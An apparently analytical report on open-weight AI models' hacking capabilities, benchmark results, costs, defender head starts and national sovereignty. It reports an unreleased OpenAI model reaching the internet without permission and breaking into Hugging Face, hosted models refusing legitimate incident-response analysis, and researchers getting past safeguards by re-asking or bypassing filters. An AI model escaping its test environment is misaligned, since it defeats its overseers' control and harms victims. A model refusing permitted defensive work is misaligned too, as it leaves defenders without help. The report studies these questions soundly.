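AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would normally need:

- 18 tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst.
- 25 call for one to three years of security experience.
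- 19 call for three to ten years.
- 8 call for more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts per task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test used practice networks. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models even when it was released seven months earlier.

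AISI estimates from these results that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The four-month figure has better support because it comes from 70 tasks, while the seven-month figure comes from a handful of networks. Commey points out that AISI has not published a breakdown by model for 2025, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

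The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the practice network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only if the model fails partly by chance, and not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because a step was too hard or because they lost track of a long task.

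The saving is clearer for tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These prices cover only model use. An attacker also has to pay for skilled people and a way into the target, and a defender has to pay for repairs.

Later that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The network was built with a way through it and had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. K3's one success therefore suggests little more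 than that it can break into small, badly protected networks once it has a foothold.

### How GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers one difficult part of the long attack that the practice networks test. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The score depends on how much control the exploit gains, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker make the program run any code they choose.

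Open models were weak at this until August. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) scored GLM-5.2 at 21% of the available points, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the joint test, K3 scored 32% but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The next month, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compared the model with Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview produced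 56 (just under 14%), a difference that could easily be chance. The study also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and customers who worry about open weights may prefer to buy from Anthropic. Its researchers also chose the comparison. But other organisations have tested the model and also found a large improvement. On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its study, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

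Japan's AI Safety Institute published the most detailed independent results. On 2 October it reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published very different results on 30 October, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Flaws on which it reached at least the middle of five levels | Flaws on which it reached the top level |
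|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

The institute nearly missed this because GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 in the first round, far below GLM-5.2. The model had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The testers changed three settings in the software that connects the model to its tools, and the score rose to 8.34. CAISI reported about 9.8 on the same benchmark, but it counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese testers made one. A low score for an open model may therefore reflect the test set-up more than the model, and attackers can keep trying other set-ups.

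The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits but was well behind the best closed models at carrying out a whole attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as trailing the leaders.

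Some of GLM-5.3's skill may come from memory. Irregular hid new flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reproduced parts of the original code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what was changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were in the program from the start, which are the kind attackers and defenders most want to find. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, since its flaws and published exploits for them may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. A V8 exploit also doesn't by itself give an attacker control of a computer, because a real browser isolates V8 from the rest of the machine.

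GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI credits the improvement to further training on practice tasks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2 in June. A state or a large company with enough chips and good engineers could have trained it further in the same way, so it had a possible substitute before GLM-5.3 came out. The release gave everyone else the result of training that almost none of them could have done themselves.

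### The missing record of attacks

People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. Three days after Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could benefit too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that both sides of the argument over open weights can cite the release in their favour.

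So far there is little public evidence of harm. In October Nathan Lambert, who had called the alarm over open-weight hacking models "fearmongering" in April, observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The attack on Taiwan's government reported in August happened before Z.AI published the model's downloadable weights at the end of that month. There is some evidence that attackers use open models more generally. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports, cited by Japan's AI Safety Institute, of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud systems they had taken over. This gives them privacy and free computing power, which the victim pays for.

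Lambert made his observation within about two months of the release, and a serious intrusion can take longer than that to plan, carry out and discover. Investigators would also struggle to tell which model an attacker had used. Anthropic could describe the Chinese and Russian operations on Claude in detail because it had the records. If the same groups had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, their victims might have found the malware and the stolen passwords but no sign of the model. The public record will therefore tend to show more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if attackers use both equally.

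Still, the lack of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of beginners break into large companies, some of them would have been careless enough to get caught or boast about it. The lack of known attacks is much weaker evidence against quiet attacks by a few skilled groups.

### States, criminals and beginners

States with strong hacking units probably gain little beyond secrecy, because they already employ people who write exploits and can get good models in other ways. A state that lacks both its own specialists and reliable access to closed models is in a position more like a criminal group's.

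Organised criminals probably gain the most per group. Saxe describes an underground economy in which some people sell access to networks they have broken into, and others handle payments or trade in attack tools. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already holding a foothold in the network, which is what access sellers provide. A group can therefore buy the part of the attack that the test leaves out and use a model for much of the rest. Saxe thinks that no single task holds most such groups back, and that the large change would come from a few people supervising teams of AI agents through every stage of an attack.

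An unreliable model is also more useful to criminals than to spies. Suppose K3 had the same one-in-ten chance against a real target as it had on the practice network. A ransomware gang that attacked ten similar companies would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one, and any of them would do. An intelligence agency that wanted files from one particular ministry would have a 10% chance, and a failed attempt might alert the ministry. Real defenders would lower both figures, but the gang could still make up for a weak model by attacking more targets.

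The fees are not much of an obstacle for beginners. Japan's AI Safety Institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679, or about $85 for each flaw on which it reached the top level. Running the model privately is harder. eWeek gives its size as 700 billion parameters and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it as 320 billion. Either is far too large for an ordinary home computer, so beginners will mostly need someone else to host it.

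Users of an open model also need to get the set-up right. Professional testers at a national institute got almost nothing out of GLM-5.3 on their first try, and a beginner might have given up. This barrier would fall quickly if someone published a good set-up, as often happens with popular models.

Commey assumes that opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a comparable capability, so nearly all of the model's value to them comes from its release. It is unclear how large that value is. In the tests described here the models worked on their own, so the results don't show how a beginner using one would choose a target, respond when something went wrong or avoid arrest. According to Commey, nobody has measured how many people could become attackers only through easy public access, or how much harm they would do.

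Hackers could already download GLM-5.2 and K3, so GLM-5.3 helped them only as far as it improved on those two. The improvement was large for writing exploits, where the Japanese testers saw top-level results on eight flaws, up from none with GLM-5.2. It was probably much smaller for scam messages, simple malware and sorting stolen data, because older models already do these well enough.

### The Hugging Face incident

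Defenders can gain from an open-weight release for a reason that has little to do with price or skill. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Commey's summary of the company's report, Hugging Face staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, work out what had happened and identify which passwords and keys were no longer safe.

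The team first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards treated a request to analyse them as an attack. The team then finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence from reaching an outside company.

OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased research models as the main cause of the intrusion. The company had been testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the model had reached the internet without permission. Hugging Face was therefore defending against an AI system with fewer restrictions than the closed models it could use to investigate. No open release caused the attack, and Commey notes that the incident doesn't show that an open release would have prevented it.

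The case also doesn't show how much GLM-5.2's release in particular added. If Z.AI had kept the weights private, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek's V4-Pro or another open model. The substitute might have been slower or less accurate, but refusals probably wouldn't have blocked the work for long, since AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The incident is better evidence for the value of having some capable open model available. Hugging Face also had engineers who could set one up during an emergency. A hospital whose provider refused the same request would probably have had to call in a security firm.

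Hugging Face did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. It recommended that they keep them, and that security teams have a tested model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject. Commey suggests two ways to get most of this benefit without publishing weights:

- A developer could give vetted responders a private copy of a model to run on their own systems.
- A provider could offer an emergency service with fewer refusals to responders whose identity it has checked, and keep records for later review.

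Either arrangement would reduce what an open release adds for a national response team or a large bank, which could get approval in advance. It would help much less for the volunteers who maintain a small piece of widely used software, since they are unlikely to be on any list of approved users. Commey's missing quantities also include how often providers block legitimate security work and how long it takes to get an exception, neither of which can be estimated from one well-documented incident.

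### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders before attackers have anything comparable, so that the defenders can find and fix flaws first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 without putting it on general sale, and launched Project Glasswing to provide it for defensive work. Fasano and colleagues report that the project's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

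Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.AI also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without either.

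The defender head start only works if protection is in place before attackers get a similar model. Commey's fifth proposition gives the chance of this:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish putting protection in place, λ is the adversary's yearly substitution rate, and τ (tau) is the time in years until the developer releases the model to everyone. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that, given unlimited time, the defenders would finish before the adversary found a substitute. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the defenders finish before both the adversary and the release, assuming the two sides work independently and at constant rates.

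In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversary takes three months (λ = 4), and the head start lasts a year (τ = 1). The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the part in brackets is 0.989, so the defenders' chance of success is about 11%. A longer head start would hardly help, because even with no time limit the chance is only 11.1%. If the defenders worked twice as fast, their chance would rise to almost 20%.

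The table compares this case with Commey's baseline, in which defenders take nearly five months on average and the adversary almost 13. All of these rates are illustrative.

| Length of head start | Slow defenders, fast adversary (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | Commey's baseline (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2% | 9% |
| 20 weeks | 9% | 53% |
| One year | 11% | 70% |
| No limit | 11% | 72% |

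Z.AI's delay lasted two weeks. For defenders to have an even chance of success against the baseline adversary in that time, they would need to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and get it installed within about 20 days on average. A few well-organised companies may manage that for their own systems, but most organisations using a vulnerable program will not. The delay was more useful for final safety testing than for giving defenders a head start.

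Glasswing had no fixed end, but about 20 weeks passed between its launch and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The baseline gives a 53% chance that a given piece of protection was in place by then and that no adversary had found a substitute earlier. If adversaries had no other route before GLM-5.3, the chance would be 62%. Either would be a real benefit but would leave a large share of the flaws open. AISI's lag of four to seven months is a reasonable guide to how long such programmes are likely to have. A developer can't extend that time by keeping its own model private for longer if a rival is about to publish an equal one.

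Commey's formula describes a typical defender and assumes that the fix works and that no participant leaks the model. It leaves out coverage, which a separate part of the analysis deals with. A head start for 50 large companies does not directly help a town council that uses none of their software. Owners must also fix the flaws once they are found, and the count of 10,000 does not include how many they have fixed. eWeek's report on GLM-5.3 mentions 2,436 vulnerabilities logged in 269 open-source projects, an average of nine per project, and many such projects have only a few people to handle them. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted findings, ranks them and passes them to the people who can act on them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws.

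An article in Lawfare, a US national security site, argues that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors, which it calls "an unwinnable battle", and focus on better security instead. The evidence supports improving security more than it supports giving up on restricting access. GLM-5.3 appeared within five months of Mythos Preview, but defenders used those months to find thousands of flaws. They would have had less time if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April.

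A head start can even make some organisations less safe. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this by giving the model both the flaw and the fix, and GLM-5.3 is the first open model to do it well. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase. A large company that installs fixes within days faces little risk from this, but a small firm or hospital that takes months may be exposed to more attackers than before. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that security teams use test results like its own to decide which fixes to install first, but it has not yet tested whether this improves their choices.

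## Firms and governments that cannot train a frontier model

Criminals and spies gain from an open-weight release partly because a provider might refuse or expose them, but a lawful firm seldom faces that risk. It can open an account with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google today, and the model it rents will usually be better than any it could download. Because it has almost no wait for a substitute, the earlier formula implies that a release should add almost nothing.

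The formula gives that answer because it counts only capability. Hosted access also comes with a price, a data policy and terms that the provider or its government can change. NVIDIA's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights let customers control their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one provider. The technology companies that signed it include NVIDIA, Microsoft and Dell, according to the think tank CEPA. The signatories sell chips, servers and cloud services used to run open models, so each claimed benefit needs independent evidence.

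### How much firms use open models

Two measures of adoption seem to contradict each other. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that three providers handled about 88% of US companies' use of language models through APIs. That leaves about 12% for all other providers, open or closed. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection AI, cites the 88% figure as a warning about concentration. But *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

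Both figures can be right. Menlo's estimate predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and it misses models that firms run on their own machines. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily. Its 61% figure for Chinese models is a share of tokens, not of spending or customers, so a start-up that sorts millions of documents with a cheap model counts for more than a bank that asks an expensive one a few hard questions.

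OpenRouter's users also send their text to somebody else's servers. They get the low price of an open model, but little of the privacy or control that its supporters emphasise.

Some well-known products rely on open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 2026. Cursor says that about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model went into the base model, and the rest into its own training.

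The release probably helped Cursor more than it helped Airbnb. Airbnb could have rented a small closed model for the same work at a somewhat higher price. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI to sell coding tools, and neither is likely to give a rival the weights of a leading model to build on.

### What self-hosting costs

Open models are often cheaper even when someone else runs them. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per solved task as Claude Opus 4.6. The cheaper model can still be the worse choice if it fails too often. Suppose a completed job is worth $30 to a firm, the closed model always succeeds at $15.17 a job, and the open one costs $6.12. If a failure wastes only the fee, the open model is the better choice as long as it succeeds at least 70% of the time. If the job is worth $200, the open model has to succeed more than 95% of the time. Firms therefore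 have good reason to use cheap open models for routine work and the best closed models for work where failure is expensive.

In June, open models still trailed closed ones on ordinary office work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on a test of producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos, compared with 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 86% of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8 would win about 63%.

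Running a large model privately saves money only at high volume. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The break-even point against Kimi K3, on the 32 rented chips that Hyperstack used, works out as follows:

1. A firm whose jobs involve three tokens of reading for each token of writing pays Anthropic an average of $16 per million.
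2. The chips cost $64 an hour, so they are cheaper only if the firm processes more than 4 million tokens an hour, day and night.
3. Two engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each raise the break-even point to about 6.9 million tokens an hour.
4. If staff use the model for only 40 hours a week but the firm pays for the chips all week, it has to process nearly 29 million tokens in each working hour.

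This comparison still makes self-hosting look better than it is, because the firm could also pay another company to run the open model. If that company charged 40% of Anthropic's price, the firm would need to process 10 million tokens an hour, instead of 4 million, to break even on rent alone. Anthropic also charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored, which lowers the bill for firms that repeatedly send the same long documents.

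Self-hosting a small model costs much less. One chip can hold gpt-oss-120b and, at the same rate of $2 an hour, costs about $17,500 a year. A firm that has to label millions of insurance claims may need nothing larger. Self-hosting therefore suits steady, narrow work, while a firm with occasional or very varied needs will usually do better to rent access to a hosted model.

Open models may also lower prices for customers who never use them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic face rivals whose models are cheaper and which customers can run and modify themselves. Anthropic's newer model costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, which was priced at $10 and $50. Competition from open models may have contributed to the lower price, but so may cheaper computation and competition between closed providers.

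### Privacy and control over changes

A firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to trust a provider's promise about data, which can change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this hurt its relations with customers. A hospital or law firm that must not leave copies of its files with outsiders would have had to use another model.

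A release can give a firm or government that cannot train a frontier model nearly the whole value of the open model, if it runs the model itself. The analyst firm theCUBE Research rates open weights highly for control, but warns that customers without the staff to maintain them will outsource the work and give up some of that control.

Providers can also change a model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block some harmless requests at first. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, which is useful to a bank that has spent months checking the model's answers. But the bank keeps the model's faults too, and has to find and install improvements itself.

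Protection against losing access to a hosted model has only modest value for most firms. Suppose the hosted model is worth 1 a year to a firm, an open model is worth 0.8, and the firm has a 10% chance each year of losing all hosted access for three months. The expected loss is 0.025 a year. Switching permanently to the open model would avoid that loss but give up 0.2 a year. Keeping a tested open model in reserve would recover 0.02 of the expected loss and let the firm use the better model the rest of the time. The reserve works only if the firm can get chips to run it during the outage, when thousands of others may be looking for chips too.

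Open models aren't entirely safe from withdrawal either. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) refers to reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes such bans and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. A ban wouldn't delete copies already downloaded, but a listed company would have to stop using them, while a criminal group could carry on.

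### The US order of June 2026

Governments outside the United States and China can also rent closed models, but the companies that provide them answer to a foreign state. In June 2026, these governments saw what can happen as a result.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
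| 13 June | Z.AI gives GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The US government allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and it took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

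A report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws, prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people over an ability that weaker models also had. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but it describes tests that others could repeat.

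Access came back in stages and on new terms. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the ban on Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Four days later he lifted the controls on both. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

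In a similar incident that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts of Z.AI's response differ by a few days. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the company released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the order. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, says subscribers got hosted access on 13 June and everyone else could download the weights on 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say the timing was no coincidence. Z.AI may have chosen the timing and marketing, but it can't have trained a model with 753 billion parameters overnight, so it would have released the model anyway.

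Most of the people who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, which was a better replacement than GLM-5.2 and did better on the office tasks above. For them, the June order meant using a slightly older model for 18 days. Governments had more reason to worry about the next order, which might cover every American model or last for years.

### National models built on foreign weights

*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reports that the European Union emphasised digital sovereignty after the order, and that a minister from the United Arab Emirates described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy". Open weights were already a common way to pursue that goal. In April, the US think tank CNAS (2026) observed that countries increasingly saw them as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier.

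Singapore's national programme, SEA-LION, for example, adapts existing models to the languages of South-East Asia, which large developers have often neglected. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google, and it now builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Using existing models saves Singapore the cost of training a large one from scratch. When a better base model appears, Singapore can change suppliers and keep its own training data and the engineers who know how to use it.

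Poland announced its PLLuM models in February 2025 and built them wholly or partly on the weights of the French company Mistral. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built on Mistral's models, including Danish and Bulgarian ones, and describes the company as the closest thing to a leading open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China. The paper also warns that many national projects will have to find another base model if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed.

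Both programmes give their countries a model that nobody can switch off and that local engineers can improve, but neither gives its country the ability to train a frontier model. Each therefore needs somebody else to publish a better base model every year or so. If a country's model starts six months behind the frontier and no new base appears for a year, it will be about 18 months behind, minus whatever its engineers make up on their own.

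Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all stop at once. Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance of ending their open releases next year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop is under 3%. If all three are Chinese and a single decision in Beijing would end all their releases, the chance is 30%. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) found that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, so reality is closer to the second case.

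### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal covers models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad. It exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and anything already published. The ministry said companies could still export most AI technologies freely, and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

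The US order cut off hosted access but did not affect published files. Under China's draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese companies' servers, but new downloads might need approval. A government that chose Chinese weights to avoid relying on a foreign provider could then find hosted access easier to get from China than new weights.

Analysts disagree about how far Beijing will go. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect three tiers: free release for basic models, security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. After the draft appeared, Vivek Chilukuri saw a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights in CNAS's *A Closing Door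 on Open Weights?*. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) is milder, arguing that Beijing isn't stopping open releases now but is making clear that it can.

The quick registrations support the milder view for now. They are also evidence that, between September and October, a release came to require a government procedure as well as a company's decision. An estimate of a country's substitution rate should now include the chance that this procedure becomes slower or stricter.

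### Chips and the kind of dependence

A national model also needs chips. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* points out that a country which buys American AI infrastructure still depends on the United States for upgrades and replacements. A ministry that runs Qwen on Nvidia hardware therefore depends on the United States for new hardware as well as on China for new models.

The European think tank CFG concludes that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Lawfare compares the situation with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in Africa. Ethiopia couldn't do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits a country that buys Chinese chips, data centres and support along with the model, but it fits much less well if the country downloads only the weights,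 since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 run on Nvidia chips with free software.

These dependencies also differ in how quickly a cutoff does harm. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the order. A country that loses its supply of new weights falls behind over months, and one that can't import chips can keep using its existing servers until they wear out. *Let’s make China work for us, securely (2026)*, an Indian opinion article, argues on similar grounds that a Chinese model on Indian hardware may leave India more sovereign than an American model on American servers. I think this is right for essential services, where having time to find a replacement matters a great deal. It is much less convincing as a claim of independence, because the country still has to find a replacement.

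Keeping everything inside the country can also make a service more fragile. CNAS describes how the United Arab Emirates' rules on storing data domestically limited the use of backup data centres abroad. A government could keep copies of the weights in several friendly countries at little cost, but in an emergency it would have to let some of its data be moved there too.

### Universities and safety researchers

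Some research requires access to a model's internal workings, which a chat window doesn't provide. To find out how a model represents a lie, for example, researchers may need to record the numbers it computes as it answers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. To test how easily someone could remove its safeguards, they have to retrain it. A better closed model can't replace an open one for this work unless its developer gives researchers this access, which few outsiders get. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts such research among the main benefits of open weights, but proposes that openness depend on a risk assessment.

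Most university groups can't run the largest models, and many small open ones already exist. A new release therefore helps them most when it does something the earlier ones don't, such as planning over long tasks or detecting that it is being tested.

### Whether openness spreads power

Open weights arguably help most those who would otherwise have no safe way to use a capable model. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that they let activists resist authoritarian governments. An activist may have no safe alternative if the government blocks foreign services or a provider might hand over records. A clinic that can't send patients' files abroad may be in the same position.

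By contrast, CEPA argues that computing power becomes the deciding factor as Chinese and American models approach parity. Suppose a cloud company can run 10,000 copies of a model and a small firm can run ten. If neither had a comparable model before, a release lets the company do a thousand times as much extra work as the firm. If the company already had one, only the firm gains, but the company can still do a thousand times as much work.

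The number of copies others can run matters to a user only if they are competing. A clinic that runs ten copies helps its patients no matter how many a cloud company runs. But an activist hiding from a government is competing with it, and the government can download the same model, run thousands more copies in its own data centres and use them to search every citizen's messages. The release helps the activist only if a few private copies help someone in hiding more than those thousands of extra copies help the government search.

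## Whether the capability would have spread anyway

All the gains described so far depend on how long users would otherwise have waited for a comparable model. Defenders of a release often argue that the wait would have been short because the capability was about to spread anyway. It could spread because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper, so more people can afford it, or because another developer trains one and publishes the weights. Training costs will very likely keep falling, but it takes years for them to come within reach of people with small budgets. Published weights can reach everyone within months, but only if somebody decides to publish them.

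### Cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how falling costs spread a capability. Better chips give developers more computation per dollar, and better algorithms produce a better model from the same computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

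Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the developers already ahead, gets a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has a much better model.

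The largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else, and they keep many of their best algorithms secret, so their lead can grow. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a bigger budget no longer brings any useful improvement. But a tiny lead can still decide the outcome when models compete directly, as in financial trading.

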